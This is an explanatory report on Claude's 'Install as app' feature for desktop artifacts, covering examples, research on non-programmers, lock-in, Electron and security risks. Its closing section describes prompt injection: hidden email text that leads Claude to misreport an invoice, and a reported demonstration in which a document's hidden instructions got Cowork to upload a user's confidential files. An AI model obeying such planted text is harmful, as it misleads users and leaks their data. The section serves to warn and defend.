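Nicolas (2026) reports in *Claude hat uns für 18 Euro zehn Mac-Apps programmiert* that the editors of ifun.de no longer search the App Store for help with many small problems, because having Claude build something is often faster. The claim is about small tools that fit one person's needs, and Nicolas excludes complex programs such as Photoshop and the video editor Final Cut.

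### What Anthropic's staff made

The five apps by Anthropic's staff differ widely in size and purpose:

- **Linnet**, the image editor, has layers, which keep a photo, its caption and the background separate so that the user can move one without disturbing the others. It is the same kind of program as Photoshop, though presumably much simpler, and it shows that an artifact can have many functions.
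- **Phosphor**, the file manager, "looks made for a movie set", in Anthropic's words. Macs and Windows computers already have file managers, so its main attraction is the look. It shows that people can now have software made to suit their taste.
- **Sift**, the folder organiser, shows that one app can combine fixed rules with an AI model's judgement. A rule can move every PDF into one folder, but picking out the PDFs about the car is a better job for the model.
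- **Tern**, the terminal in which Claude explains commands, shows that the feature is also meant for developers, and for people who are still learning to type commands.
- **Vitals**, the performance display, has one job and takes a glance to use, which probably makes it the closest of the five to what a first-time maker would want.

Anthropic describes each app in a single line and doesn't say how many attempts it took. It also links to more demonstrations, which it credits to one of its engineers. People who work at an AI company probably know what to ask for and can tell when Claude has misunderstood. The apps are therefore good evidence of what the feature can run, but very little evidence of what a beginner would make with it.

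### What users have built

People were making their own Mac tools with Claude months before the update. In *Claude redefined my bond with Macs*, a July article for Digital Trends, Sarwar (2026) reports building more apps and utilities in two weeks than they had downloaded in months. The comparison depends on how much software Sarwar usually downloads, but it suggests that each tool took little effort.

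Nicolas describes several apps that the ifun.de team made over a few weeks with a Claude Pro subscription, which cost about 18 euros. The apps now run on the team's computers every day. RadioBar plays stations that the team picked. DialController assigns functions to the buttons of a desk controller whose own software the team disliked. One menu bar item shows water quality measurements from a river swimming project in Berlin, and another shows the output of a balcony solar panel. The team also made a floating television window and a converter that shrinks videos.

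The most specific example is an app for Berlin's public libraries. It lists current loans, due dates and fees, and has a button that renews all loans at once. Few companies would bother to sell such a button, but someone who borrows many books could use it every month.

Nicolas found the work surprisingly simple. The Mac didn't have Xcode, Apple's full program for developers, only the smaller command-line tools. But the editors write about Apple software for a living, so they knew what a menu bar app was and could ask for one. Someone who has never heard the term would have to describe the idea, although Claude could probably work out what they meant.

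#### A timer that took two days

Paterson explains more about what goes wrong. The account begins with a YouTube video by Sandeep Swadia, who says he isn't a programmer. In the video, Claude Code takes a few minutes to build a 25-minute focus timer from a single sentence. Eight days after the video appeared, Paterson set out to build a similar timer for fasting. It took most of two days, with breaks.

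The programming itself went quickly. Paterson started discussing the idea with Claude at about 13:00 on 18 September 2026. By about 21:30, the timer was on Paterson's phone, recording fasts and uploading them to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. Claude Code had produced 13 versions of the timer, written about 1,800 lines of code and run around 175 automated checks. It had also planned for version numbers, which Paterson hadn't thought to request.

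Most of the obstacles came from other companies' rules and services. Paterson first wanted an iPhone app, but building one requires Xcode, which runs only on a Mac, and Paterson doesn't own a Mac. Without Apple's £79-a-year developer programme, the app would also have stopped working after seven days. Paterson settled for a web page that behaves like an app. To put it online, Paterson needed an account with GitHub, which stores and publishes code, and a separate program to connect Claude Code to GitHub.

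Microsoft then required Paterson to register the timer before it could write to OneDrive, which took about 20 minutes. Paterson had asked to sign in only once, but Microsoft signs browser-based apps out after 24 hours. Even Claude's explanations assumed some knowledge. It once gave Paterson two links, one to the app and one to the code, and Paterson didn't know which was which.

"Install as app" would have removed only some of these obstacles. Anthropic hosts artifacts itself, so Paterson would not have needed GitHub. Paterson might also have avoided registering with Microsoft, if a connector could save the files to OneDrive. But Paterson wanted the timer on a phone, and installed apps run only on Mac and Windows. The feature helps most with tools used only on a computer, like the one in Swadia's video.

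#### Longer projects

More ambitious apps take longer still. Anthropic's *How a non-technical project manager built and shipped a stress management app* (2026) profiles Kostiantyn Vlasenko, who spent six weeks building Respiro, an app that detects anxiety and suggests breathing exercises, with Claude Code. The profile is promotional, and Vlasenko had won a programming contest for Claude users, so this is one of the best outcomes rather than a typical one.

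In *Lessons from a Seven-Day Claude Grind*, Voorhees (2026) describes a week of design changes to a nearly finished app that works with Apple's Reminders, and calls the results excellent.

Viticci's Storage Lens, made after the launch, also needed repeated revision after a quick start. Viticci, like Sarwar and the ifun.de editors, writes about technology professionally. No published test seems to follow a beginner from the first request to the app's icon. People who give up on an app after one evening seldom write an article about it, so first-hand accounts can show what is possible but not how often people succeed.

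### Studies of people who don't program

The earliest research was discouraging, though it quickly became dated. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of videos that programmers had made of themselves at work, concluded that success required expertise in programming and AI. The study included only programmers, so it did not show how beginners would manage.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites research by Chou and colleagues that did include non-professionals, who struggled to find and fix faults in their programs. One of them pasted 31 error messages in a row into the AI without trying to understand them. According to the paper, non-professionals were likely to have trouble with complex software "as of 2025". A timer isn't complex, and the models have improved considerably since then.

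*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) reports a survey of 162 vibe coders in three groups: people who don't code, novices and professional developers. The non-coders' main motive was that AI made software accessible to them. Novices were more interested in learning and experimenting, and professionals used vibe coding more for work. The groups also differed in how they checked what the AI produced.

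The paper calls vibe coding "partially democratising", because it lets more people create software without giving them all the expertise to evaluate it. That seems a fair description of artifacts too. But the survey included only people who were already vibe coders, so it would have missed many who tried once and stopped.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman who had studied educational management in Bucharest and had no background in software. She wanted an app for managing school trips, which was a real problem for her and her colleagues. She wrote a specification, had Google AI Studio build the app from it, tested the result and got the faults corrected. She did all this in Romanian, which is also the language of the app.

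Google's tool made significant mistakes, but she ended up with a working app without expert help. The paper says this "proves" that AI can give non-programmers the apps they need, but one person's success proves only that it can happen. She had also prepared more than most people would, by completing an online AI course in which she produced more than 20 smaller pieces of work.

Preparation of that kind may make a difference. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants used AI to recreate small apps. The researchers scored the apps on how they behaved, using criteria fixed in advance, and ignored details such as colours. Participants with better results in computer science scored higher, as did better writers.

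The finding about writing supports the view that people can now make a tool by describing it well. The finding about computer science suggests that technical knowledge still helps, perhaps because it teaches people which details to specify.

Two of the experiment's tasks were realistic, but for the third, the researchers invented an app with deliberately meaningless labels, because an AI model can infer a lot about what the user probably wants from a phrase such as "meal planner". This raises a problem with popular examples, such as the meal planner Caswell used in Tom's Guide. A single prompt may well produce a good meal planner, because the model can fill in whatever the user leaves out. A tool for one company's unusual way of handling returns has no familiar name, so its maker has to explain much more.

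### Results on paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems without a beginner directing them. It uses 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in 23 kinds of work from game development to architecture. An AI system receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional.

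In October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. The results in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November 2026, are far higher:

| Model | Projects done at least as well as a professional |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

Not everyone who makes an artifact uses the model with the top score. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 on its paid plans but recommends starting with Opus 5.5, the model that built Storage Lens, for most everyday work.

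The test probably understates Claude's ability to make small personal tools in several ways. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and many required skills such as animation that a budget calculator doesn't need. Mazeika and colleagues noted in 2025 that simple web visualisations were already well within the abilities of AI systems. The judges also applied professional standards. They rejected web games that worked but had amateurish graphics, which someone playing at home might not mind. The test also excludes projects that involve talking to the client, whereas someone making an artifact can keep asking Claude for changes.

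In other ways the test is easier than real life. Each brief had enough detail for a professional to finish the work, whereas Viticci began with one sentence. The judges had training and a finished example to compare with, which a beginner doesn't have. The test also leaves out back-end development, which is work on the part of software that runs on a server. It judges each project only once, so it can't show whether a tool would still work after six months of changes.

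The scores are more useful for showing how quickly the models are improving. In 13 months, the best score rose from one project in forty to about two in five, so studies of beginners from 2025 may understate what the same people could make today. Their findings on how well people can check the results are less likely to be out of date, because better models don't automatically improve that ability.

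### Errors and upkeep

A critic can accept all this and still object that making a tool is easier than noticing its errors and keeping it working. The owner of a budgeting app knows at once if it crashes, but if it counts a refund as spending, it still shows a plausible total, which the owner may trust for months.

*FlowCheck* (2026) shows how easily such faults arise. The researchers had three AI systems, including the older Claude Opus 4.7, each build four web apps: a speaker schedule, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. They asked for a first version, then a new feature, then a reorganisation and finally a change to an existing feature. After each stage, they compared the result with expectations they had written beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and at least one from every system.

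Storage Lens is also a web page built without ready-made frameworks, so the findings are relevant to artifacts. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. The researchers also used a fixed script, while a real user who noticed a fault could have complained and had it repaired.

Even people with some training may doubt that they can tell whether AI-written code is correct. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students who had directed AI systems in building software for a course, most often with Claude Code. While 61% believed they could write instructions that led to the result they wanted, only 36% believed they could judge whether the code was correct. Most weren't beginners, since 70% already used AI for programming at least once a day. The survey measured confidence, not skill, but people who have never seen code have even less reason to be confident.

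Claude can do part of the checking, as it did for Paterson's timer, and this catches many ordinary faults. It works less well when Claude has misunderstood the request, because its checks are likely to repeat the mistake. For example, if Claude wrongly assumes that every fast ends on the day it began, it may test that rule carefully and report that everything works.

The best reply to the objection is that a personal tool has one user, who often knows the right answer. Someone who packs parcels can see that one on the table is missing from the tracker, tell Claude, and have a corrected version within minutes. A company with a million customers has to be more careful, because a mistake affects all of them and a fix takes longer to reach them.

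This argument is convincing for timers, radio players and trackers of things the user can see. It is much less convincing when people rely on a tool for answers they can't easily work out themselves, such as an estimate of the tax they owe. Some faults, including security flaws, don't produce a wrong answer, so ordinary use won't reveal them.

A tool with one user can also affect other people. Paterson wanted the fasting times added to a spreadsheet of health records kept for a cardiologist, who would have no reason to suspect an error in the timer. Sharing an app weakens the reply further. Once five colleagues depend on the parcel tracker, its maker is doing a software developer's job, usually on top of their own.

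A tool can stop working properly even if nobody edits it. If the Berlin swimming project changed how it publishes its measurements, the ifun.de team's app might go blank or keep showing an old figure. The team would notice a blank display quickly, but an old figure could look normal. Claude could probably repair either fault in a few minutes once someone reported it.

However, each quick revision can break something that used to work. Owners can guard against this without reading any code by using the method from FlowCheck and writing down what the tool should do before they ask for a change. For a budgeting app, they could write down last month's expenses and the correct total, then re-enter the expenses after every update and check that the total still matches.

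## The case that these apps tie users to Claude

Every installed app needs an internet connection, a Claude account and the Claude desktop app. A budgeting app that passes every test its owner has written down still won't open on a train with no signal. Critics argue that people who make software this way never fully control it, and that each new tool gives them another reason to stay with Claude.

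Sneddon's article has a question above its headline about whether the feature is "the first brick in a new walled garden", a closed system in which one company decides what runs and who may use it. Sneddon answers half-jokingly that keeping "whim-ware" inside one company's product has some appeal, because AI agents send Sneddon emails every day about somebody's latest coding project. The serious worry is that AI companies will gradually make people rent their computing, and that what they rent will keep shrinking.

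Viticci is more admiring and calls the lock-in strategy "savvy". Lock-in means that people stay with a product even if they would prefer another, because leaving would take too much time or money or lose too much of their data. In a passage that Snell quotes, Viticci attributes the lock-in to "Claude's identity and capabilities", meaning roughly the login and the things only Claude can do for the app.

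AppleInsider's *Claude can now turn artifacts into semi-independent Mac apps* (2026) gives the harshest verdict, with a summary that warns of "a major caveat" that makes the apps "worth avoiding altogether". The word "semi-independent" suggests that the caveat is their reliance on Claude. If so, the advice is too sweeping. Someone who has Claude open all day risks little by installing a timer, but should think harder before keeping three years of household accounts in an installed app.

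### Cancelling, going offline and sharing

A user who cancels a paid plan but keeps the account can still use "Install as app", because the Free plan includes it. A unit converter would open as before. But the Free plan has no connectors or storage for artifacts, so a meeting preparation page would lose access to the calendar and email, and a budgeting app could no longer save expenses. Anthropic's guide to artifacts doesn't explain what happens to entries already saved, so it would be wise to copy them elsewhere before cancelling.

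Closing a Claude account stops every installed app from opening, because the apps load pages that belong to that account. Their icons may stay on the computer.

Employees have a further problem because the tools they make at work belong to a work account. Artifacts shared with the whole organisation stay available to colleagues after the maker leaves, but the maker would need a copy to keep using them elsewhere. Administrators can also set a period after which Anthropic automatically deletes artifacts, according to its Claude Code documentation. Anyone who relies on a tool at work should check whether their organisation has set one.

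Neither simple nor complicated apps will start offline. A timer that is already running would probably keep counting if the connection dropped, since its code has already loaded. An outage at Anthropic could presumably also stop apps from opening, even on a computer that is online.

#### Sharing with people who don't use Claude

A person without Claude can't run an installed app, but they can often open the artifact behind it. Anthropic's *Share artifacts* describes a link, available to owners on paid plans, that anyone can open in a browser, without signing in for most artifacts. Visitors get the page without its icon, its access to files or anything else that depends on the Claude desktop app. Any part that uses Claude or a connector won't work for them. Owners can't share an artifact by link if it connects to other websites.

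Some of these limits apply even to people with a Claude account. On the personal plans, Anthropic counts everyone except the owner as outside the owner's organisation, and outsiders can't change the information a link-shared artifact stores or use the parts of it that call Claude.

Suppose two partners have separate Pro accounts, and one makes a shopping list page and sends the other a link. The other partner can read the list after signing in but can't tick off items. If the page also has a button that asks Claude for recipes, the button works only for the partner who made the page.

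Anthropic's general guide describes more favorable terms, under which a maker can share an app that uses Claude with 10,000 people, each using their own allowance. These terms match the rules for what Anthropic calls legacy artifacts, which people made in a chat before 16 September 2026. The sharing guide covers old and new artifacts separately, so it is probably more reliable on new ones. Neither guide covers installed apps specifically, and Anthropic may apply different rules to them.

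The older artifacts were also more open in other ways. Owners on a personal plan could publish them for anyone to use and embed them on other websites, and visitors could copy the source with a button. These differences support the critics' complaint that artifacts have become harder to separate from Claude. They don't prove that Anthropic wanted to close the system, since the newer artifacts can do more and are riskier to share.

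### Taking a copy out of Claude

An artifact that Claude writes as a page consists of HTML, CSS and JavaScript, which any browser can run, but getting the file is difficult. Anthropic's guide describes no export control for new artifacts of this kind, which are the ones people can install. Anthropic does document an "Export" button for artifacts that start from a template, and controls for copying or downloading the code of legacy artifacts. However, Docs, Slides and legacy artifacts are among the kinds that users can't install.

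The user can still get the code, probably most simply by returning to the conversation and asking Claude for the page as an HTML file. Claude Code offers a better-documented way. When a user gives it the address of an artifact that someone else has shared, it saves the page's full source on the computer. It should be able to do the same with the user's own artifacts, since it can fetch and edit those too. Artifacts in Claude Code require a paid plan, so the user would also need to do this before cancelling.

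How much of the copy works depends on what the app does:

| Part of the app | In an ordinary browser, without Claude |
|---|---|
| Text, buttons, charts and calculations | Should work, even offline if all the code is in the file |
| Code from other websites, such as React | Works with an internet connection |
| Buttons for downloading a file | May need rewriting |
| Saved entries | Don't come with the page, which also needs a new place to store them |
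| Requests to the Claude model | Need new code and usually an API key |
| Calendar, email and other connectors | Need a new link to each service |
| Menu bar items and general access to files | Need another desktop program |

A mortgage calculator would therefore survive the move intact, while Viticci's Storage Lens would lose the ability to measure the disk.

Requests to the model fail because they rely on `window.claude.complete()`, a function that Claude adds to the page and ordinary browsers lack. Anthropic introduced it for this purpose in June 2025, as Willison describes in *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude*. Someone would have to replace it with a direct connection to an AI service, pay for that service and keep the API key secret.

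Saved entries are easier to overlook. An artifact can store up to 100 megabytes and 25,000 records with Anthropic, but these are separate from the page, so someone who copies only the HTML of a budgeting app loses the entries. The owner can keep them by asking Claude to add a button that saves all the entries as a spreadsheet file. Anthropic supports such downloads, though it enables them account by account.

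At least one outside developer has made a Mac app that runs the exported files. According to the maker's Product Hunt listing, *Claude Artifact Player*, it opens artifacts offline and without a browser, including ones in the file formats that React developers use. An offline player can't supply the Claude model or a user's connectors, so it suits calculators, charts and small games best.

AI also weakens lock-in. Moving from one accounting program to another once meant waiting for somebody to write a converter. The owner of an artifact can now give its code to a rival AI model, describe the missing parts and ask for a replacement. For a small tool, that might take an evening. A team with thirty connected dashboards would have to repeat the work for each one and persuade everybody to switch, which is closer to what critics mean by lock-in.

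### The dispute over Electron

Installed apps also run in the browser inside the Claude desktop app, which Anthropic built with Electron, a choice Mac users were criticising long before November. Tsai quotes Viticci's description of the result as a "hodgepodge of web technologies", the opposite of what native Apple development should represent.

In *Why is Claude an Electron App?* (February 2026), Breunig asked why Anthropic, with such good coding tools, hadn't made native programs. The company had spent $20,000 on a group of AI agents that wrote a compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can run. Yet its desktop app was a web page in a wrapper, and Breunig found it slow and buggy. In theory, Anthropic could write one detailed specification and a set of tests, then have agents produce separate native versions for Mac, Windows and Linux.

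Breunig still concluded that Electron made sense. Coding agents were very good at the first 90% of a program but needed a lot of help with the unusual cases that make up the rest. In the compiler, for example, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Three native versions would also give Anthropic three sets of bugs to fix.

In an online discussion of the article, Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote that some of the app's engineers had previously worked on Electron and preferred it. Cherny also wrote that sharing code between the website and the desktop app kept their features consistent, and that Claude was "great at" Electron, but added that the choice might change.

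Gruber disagreed in July 2026, arguing that the last 10% is hard in all software, whoever writes it, and so can't justify Electron in particular. Several of Gruber's friends, including Glenn Fleishman and Lex Friedman, had used Claude Code to make native Mac apps that met their own exacting standards. Gruber also thought that the consistency Cherny valued would guarantee that an app felt "just as wrong on all platforms".

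Gruber's own explanation was the background of Felix Rieseberg, who leads engineering for Claude Cowork and the desktop version of Claude Code. Rieseberg is one of the main people behind Electron and still helps govern the project. He had also worked on the desktop apps of Slack and Notion, both of which used Electron. This makes Cherny's point about the team's preferences more concrete but doesn't refute the other reasons. A company without Rieseberg might also have chosen to maintain one app instead of three.

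Breunig also complains about the size of Electron apps, but installed apps largely avoid this problem by sharing Claude's browser. Sharing a browser doesn't make a web page fit in with other Mac programs, though, and if the browser is slow, every app that uses it could be slow too.

Breunig's case against native versions is also weaker for personal tools. Anthropic has to support several operating systems and millions of users, but someone making a parcel tracker for one Mac needs only a Mac version. Coding models have improved since February. People who care about how a tool looks and feels now have good reason to ask Claude for a native app instead.

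### Other ways to get a desktop app

Three alternatives don't require the user to write code: a native app, Glaze (the Raycast product that Viticci compares with Anthropic's feature), and installing a web page from a browser.

| Route | What the user does | What the app can reach | What it needs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Install as app" | Describes the tool to Claude and installs it | What a web page can, plus files and programs with permission | The Claude desktop app, an account and a connection |
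| Native app made with Claude Code | Sets up Claude Code and developer tools, then describes the app | Whatever the operating system allows | The operating system it was made for |
| Glaze | Makes the app in Glaze on a Mac | What a web page can, plus functions in native Swift code | macOS and its built-in browser component |
| Web page installed from a browser | Opens an existing page and chooses to install it | What the browser allows | The browser and usually a connection |

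A native app gives the user the most independence. Once Claude Code has built it, the app can run offline, and it keeps working if the user cancels the subscription. The ifun.de editors made theirs with Apple's command-line tools, so those apps should start without Claude. If the editors cancelled, they would lose only the ability to have Claude repair the apps, and another AI model or a human developer could take over the code.

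A native app takes more work at the beginning and gives the user more responsibility later. The user has to install developer tools and may have to deal with error messages while building the app. A Mac version won't run on Windows. Giving the app to friends is awkward because macOS warns people about software that Apple hasn't notarised, and notarisation requires the paid developer programme that Paterson wanted to avoid. The app also doesn't automatically get Anthropic's permission levels, so its owner has to rely on the protections in macOS or Windows.

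**Glaze** falls between a native app and an artifact. Its apps are also web pages, but they run without another company's browser and can use native Swift code to reach Apple features that web pages can't. Users still depend on Raycast's product to make and change apps, and the apps run only on Apple's systems.

Installing a web page from a browser is the quickest option when the page already exists. Chrome and Edge can install a page as an app, and Safari can add one to the Dock. The page can send notifications if the user agrees, but it can't browse the disk or run other programs. It can also work offline if its developers built it to.

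A user could also take this last route with an artifact by opening its public link in Chrome and installing that page. This should provide an icon even on Linux, where Anthropic doesn't support installed apps. Anthropic would still host the page unless the user put the exported HTML on another hosting service, as Paterson did with the fasting timer, and installed it from there.

A native app is the better choice for a tool that has to work offline or last for many years. "Install as app" is better for a tool that needs the user's calendar or the Claude model every day, since that tool would depend on online services anyway.

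### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft offer

Other AI companies already offer something like artifacts. fone.tips' *how to use claude artifacts* compares the panel beside a Claude conversation to Canvas in Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI also has Codex Sites, a counterpart to the artifacts that programmers publish from Claude Code.

The Executive Brief's *Anthropic adds Claude Code Artifacts* reports that business customers can't host Codex Sites or Claude Code artifacts independently, because each relies on its vendor's systems. This is only partly right for Claude, because Claude Code writes an artifact as a file, and a company can put an ordinary HTML page on its own server. It would lose the connectors, comments and automatic updates. Moving to OpenAI might therefore replace one dependence with another.

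If a tool's owner can open it at a web address, Google Chrome or Microsoft Edge can usually give it an icon and a window, which matches the most visible part of Anthropic's feature. It is harder to match the way the feature lets the same tool manage files or sit in the menu bar, with one assistant handling the permissions. It is less clear whether OpenAI, Google or Microsoft offers that for the tools their assistants make.

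### Apple and the App Store

Viticci thinks Apple should be "very concerned", because people could come to see their computers as places to run Claude's tools instead of Apple's. Someone who gets a disk analyser, a timer and a file manager from Claude has less reason to visit the App Store, and less reason to stay with the Mac if all those tools also run on Windows.

The immediate threat to the App Store looks small. Mac users could already download software from any website, so the App Store never controlled the Mac as it controls the iPhone, and apps made from Claude artifacts don't run on iPhones. Developers who sell small utilities, particularly by subscription, have the most to fear. A customer might now try to replace a product like Paterson's £68 fasting app.

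Snell is more interested in how quickly such tools are improving than in the feature's present limits, which include what Snell calls "clever hacks". Snell wants Apple to offer a simple way to build apps soon, one that doesn't look like Xcode. If Apple did, people could describe an app and get a native one without Claude's browser, but they might then depend on an Apple account and Apple's rules instead.

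Anthropic already plays part of an app store's role by deciding who can open a shared app and whose apps may ask for full computer access. A developer who avoids Apple's rules by making an artifact therefore still has to follow Anthropic's. However, Anthropic doesn't review the apps, and its announcement doesn't present the feature as a way to sell them.

### The case for sharing one system

Defenders of the design can reply that people depend on Claude because it does the work they wanted to avoid. Anthropic argues that automatic updates make apps simpler to build and maintain, for office workers as well as developers. It made a similar case in June 2025 in *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude*, which promised to spare developers "the complexity and cost of scaling for a growing audience".

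Much of this is true. The shared browser, the account and the connection each save the user some work, and Paterson's fasting timer shows how much work there can be.

But the argument explains some requirements better than others. An app that summarises the morning's email needs an account and a connection, whoever designs it, but a timer needs neither. Anthropic could let the Claude desktop app save the last version of a page and open it offline, as browsers already do for some websites. Updates could wait until the connection returned.

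If the owner of a shared app stops sharing it, Claude has to be online to detect the change, so an offline copy could keep running with access to someone's files. That is a good reason to check a colleague's app before it opens, but a much weaker reason to check a timer that the user made and has never shared.

The lock-in argument is therefore strongest for the simplest apps, which benefit least from Claude's servers but still can't start without them. This doesn't prove that Anthropic intended to lock users in. The company may have built one system for every kind of app because it was quicker, and the feature is still in beta. An option to save a standalone copy would answer much of the criticism, and users who want automatic updates could keep them. For now, owners can back up their apps by saving the HTML and a spreadsheet of their entries after each important change.

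## The case that the apps are a security risk

A budgeting app could delete the wrong folder or send bank statements to a stranger, and keeping a copy of the app only protects its owner from losing it. "Install as app" makes such harm more serious than with ordinary artifacts, because a web page can now run programs and change files if the user allows it.

Four things could go wrong. Claude could make a mistake in code that the user can't read. Someone could share an app designed to do harm. A website that supplies part of an app could later change that part. An email that the app passes to Claude could contain text written to mislead it.

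Tsai and Cornelißen warn about the feature's security, as does Antipov (2026) in *Программисты могут нервно курить в сторонке. Claude превращает идеи в приложения*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab. None of them reports an attack through an installed app or a specific flaw in the feature. But the feature was less than two weeks old in early December, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it is safe. Better evidence comes from similar products and older research.

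### Mistakes in code the user can't read

Suppose Claude writes the photo-renaming tool so that it names each picture by its date alone. Two pictures from the same day then get the same name, and if the tool overwrites files, the second replaces the first. A user who clicks "Allow" could start with 800 pictures from a two-week holiday and end up with 14, though nobody meant any harm.

A security flaw is harder to notice, because the app works normally until someone exploits it. Installed apps are web pages, so one possible flaw is cross-site scripting, in which a page runs outside text as if it were its own code. For example, a meeting preparation page might display the subject lines of emails. If Claude wrote the page carelessly, an attacker could send an email with JavaScript in the subject line, and the page would run it. The damage would mostly be limited to that page in a browser tab,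 but in an installed app with full computer access, the attacker's code could probably use that access too.

Antipov says logic errors and unsafe data handling are typical problems in AI-generated code. The *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* from Veracode, which sells software security testing, measured how common some of these problems are. Veracode gave more than 100 AI models the same 80 programming tasks, which covered four well-known flaws in four programming languages. Each task was a piece of code with a gap that the model could fill safely or unsafely. An automated scanner found a flaw in 45% of the answers. In tasks where cross-site scripting was possible, 86% of the answers were vulnerable to it.

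Veracode chose tasks in which a flaw was possible, so the figures don't mean that 45% of all AI-written code is unsafe. But a whole program has many places where a flaw is possible, and one flaw may be enough for an attacker. The models of 2025 were also much weaker programmers than Claude Opus 5.5. However, Veracode found that newer models had become better at writing working code without becoming much better at writing safe code, so a more capable model doesn't guarantee safer code.

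#### Apps that exposed their users' data

Lovable, like Claude, builds web apps from descriptions. In May 2025, the news site Semafor reported that an employee of Replit, a competitor, and a colleague had scanned 1,645 apps made with Lovable. In 170 of them, about one in ten, anyone could access information about the app's users, including names, email addresses, financial details and secret API keys.

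The apps kept their data in online databases, and the rules on who could read which entries were missing or too weak. An owner testing such an app would not have noticed the problem, because they would have logged in, found their own entries and concluded that the app worked.

This mistake is less likely with artifacts because Anthropic provides the storage and the login, so neither the user nor Claude has to set up a database for a budgeting app. But the person who builds an artifact can still choose shared storage where personal storage was needed, and everyone who used the app could then see a manager's notes on salaries. Claude displays a notice about shared storage, so people can catch the problem if they read the notice and understand that others will be able to see what they type.

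#### What the permission levels do about mistakes

The default access level is the best protection against mistakes. A unit converter that can't reach the disk can't delete files, even if Claude wrote it badly. Once an app has full access, Anthropic's permission system offers little protection, because it records that the user agreed to run the code but doesn't test whether the code is correct.

The user can ask Claude to look for faults, and often should, but even Anthropic doesn't present such checks as complete. On the day Anthropic launched installed apps, Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reported the company's warning that Claude Ship, its new service for reviewing changes to code, may miss security vulnerabilities. That service is mainly for professional developers, who can read the code themselves, whereas someone who made a photo tool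 by describing it usually can't.

### Apps made by someone else

An attacker could share a free invoice tool that copies the user's documents. On the personal plans, Anthropic's authorship rule blocks the simplest version of this attack, because an outsider's app can't get full computer access even if the user wants to grant it.

The attacker could instead make an app that asks for valuable information directly, for example with a convincing bank login form. An installed app has its own icon and window, and probably no address bar to show where the page comes from.

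To benefit, the attacker would have to get the password out of the app. Anthropic's limits on link sharing block connections to other websites and prevent outsiders from changing stored data. If those limits also cover installed apps, they would close two obvious routes. The attacker could still use a connector if the user had allowed the app to send email.

An attacker may find it easier to persuade the user to become the app's author, which the authorship rule does nothing to stop. The attacker could publish the code with instructions to paste it into a new chat "to unlock all features", and the app could then probably ask for full access. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026), an article from a site about Mac software, describes a similar trick called ClickFix, in which attackers get people to paste malicious commands into the Mac's terminal program.

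#### A new supply chain for IT departments

Colleagues can share more powerful apps with each other than strangers can, if their organisation allows it. Smith (2026) argues in *Claude's AI-Built Tools Move to the Desktop*, an article for the trade site DevOps.com, that IT departments inherit a new software supply chain as a result. This chain is everything that goes into a program before it reaches the user, including the people who write it, the ready-made code they borrow and the system that delivers updates. Smith sees new opportunities in AI-powered software creation, but also risks to security and to governance, which is an organisation's control over what its staff run.

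An IT department normally manages its software supply chain by approving products. It knows which company makes the accounting program, which version the staff have and whom to call when something breaks. Apps made from Claude artifacts don't fit this system well. An accountant might make an invoice tool on Monday, share it with six colleagues on Tuesday and ask Claude for three changes by Friday. The tool has no publisher in the usual sense. An attacker who took over the accountant's Claude account could change the tool, and all six colleagues would get the new version automatically.

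Companies have faced a similar risk for decades from spreadsheets that employees built and others came to rely on. Some contained macros, small programs that attackers learned to exploit. Claude lets people build such tools faster and without technical training, so IT departments will probably have many more to deal with.

Anthropic's switches for organisations reduce the danger considerably, since neither Team nor Enterprise allows full access by default. In the example of the stolen account, Claude would also prompt each of the six colleagues to approve the altered tool's permissions again. But the switches only limit what apps may do, so an administrator can't use them to find out what the invoice tool is for or who will repair it when the accountant leaves. Smith's argument is therefore strongest for companies that turn on full access for everyone without keeping a list of the tools that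 use it.

### Outside content that changes after approval

Code that an app loads from another website can change without a new permission request, and such code has turned harmful before. In February 2024, a new owner took over polyfill.io, a web address that supplied code to help older browsers display modern pages. That June, the security company Sansec reported that the address was delivering malicious code to visitors of more than 100,000 websites. The code sent some phone users to a betting site, even though the owners of those websites hadn't changed anything.

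An installed app that loaded code this way would have the same weakness, and the harm could be greater if the app had full access. Keeping all the code inside the page, as in Storage Lens, largely removes the risk. If an app needs code from elsewhere, Claude can add a digital fingerprint of the approved file. The browser checks the file against that fingerprint each time it loads the file, and refuses to run the code if they don't match. This standard web technique, called subresource integrity, works only for files that aren't supposed to change. Users don't need to understand the code to ask for either step, but they do need to know that the problem exists.

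### Text that misleads Claude

An email may make an app do something harmful even if the app's code is correct, unchanged and written by its user. This attack, called prompt injection, works because an AI model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and can mistake one for the other. For example, someone might send an email with a line of white text on a white background telling Claude to describe the attached invoice as urgent and already approved. The recipient doesn't see the line, but Claude receives it when the recipient's app asks it to summarise the morning's email.

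The harm depends on what the app does with Claude's answer. If the app only displays a summary, the worst it can do is mislead the reader, which could still persuade somebody to pay a false invoice. A folder organiser like Sift might move or rename files based on the answer. An app that lets Claude choose commands and run them with full access could allow the author of the email to influence what happens on the computer.

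The guide *implement claude cowork securely*, from the security company PromptArmor, explains that this kind of attack is a particular concern for Cowork because Cowork takes in a lot of untrusted material and can also reach a lot of confidential data. In January 2026, shortly after Cowork's release, the company demonstrated an attack in which a document with hidden instructions got Claude to upload a user's confidential files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

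That attack was on Cowork, and nobody has shown that it works through an installed app. Many installed apps don't meet both conditions. A currency converter that reads exchange rates from the web has no secrets to leak, and a tool that sorts the user's own photos receives little text from strangers. An app that reads incoming email and has full access to the disk meets both.

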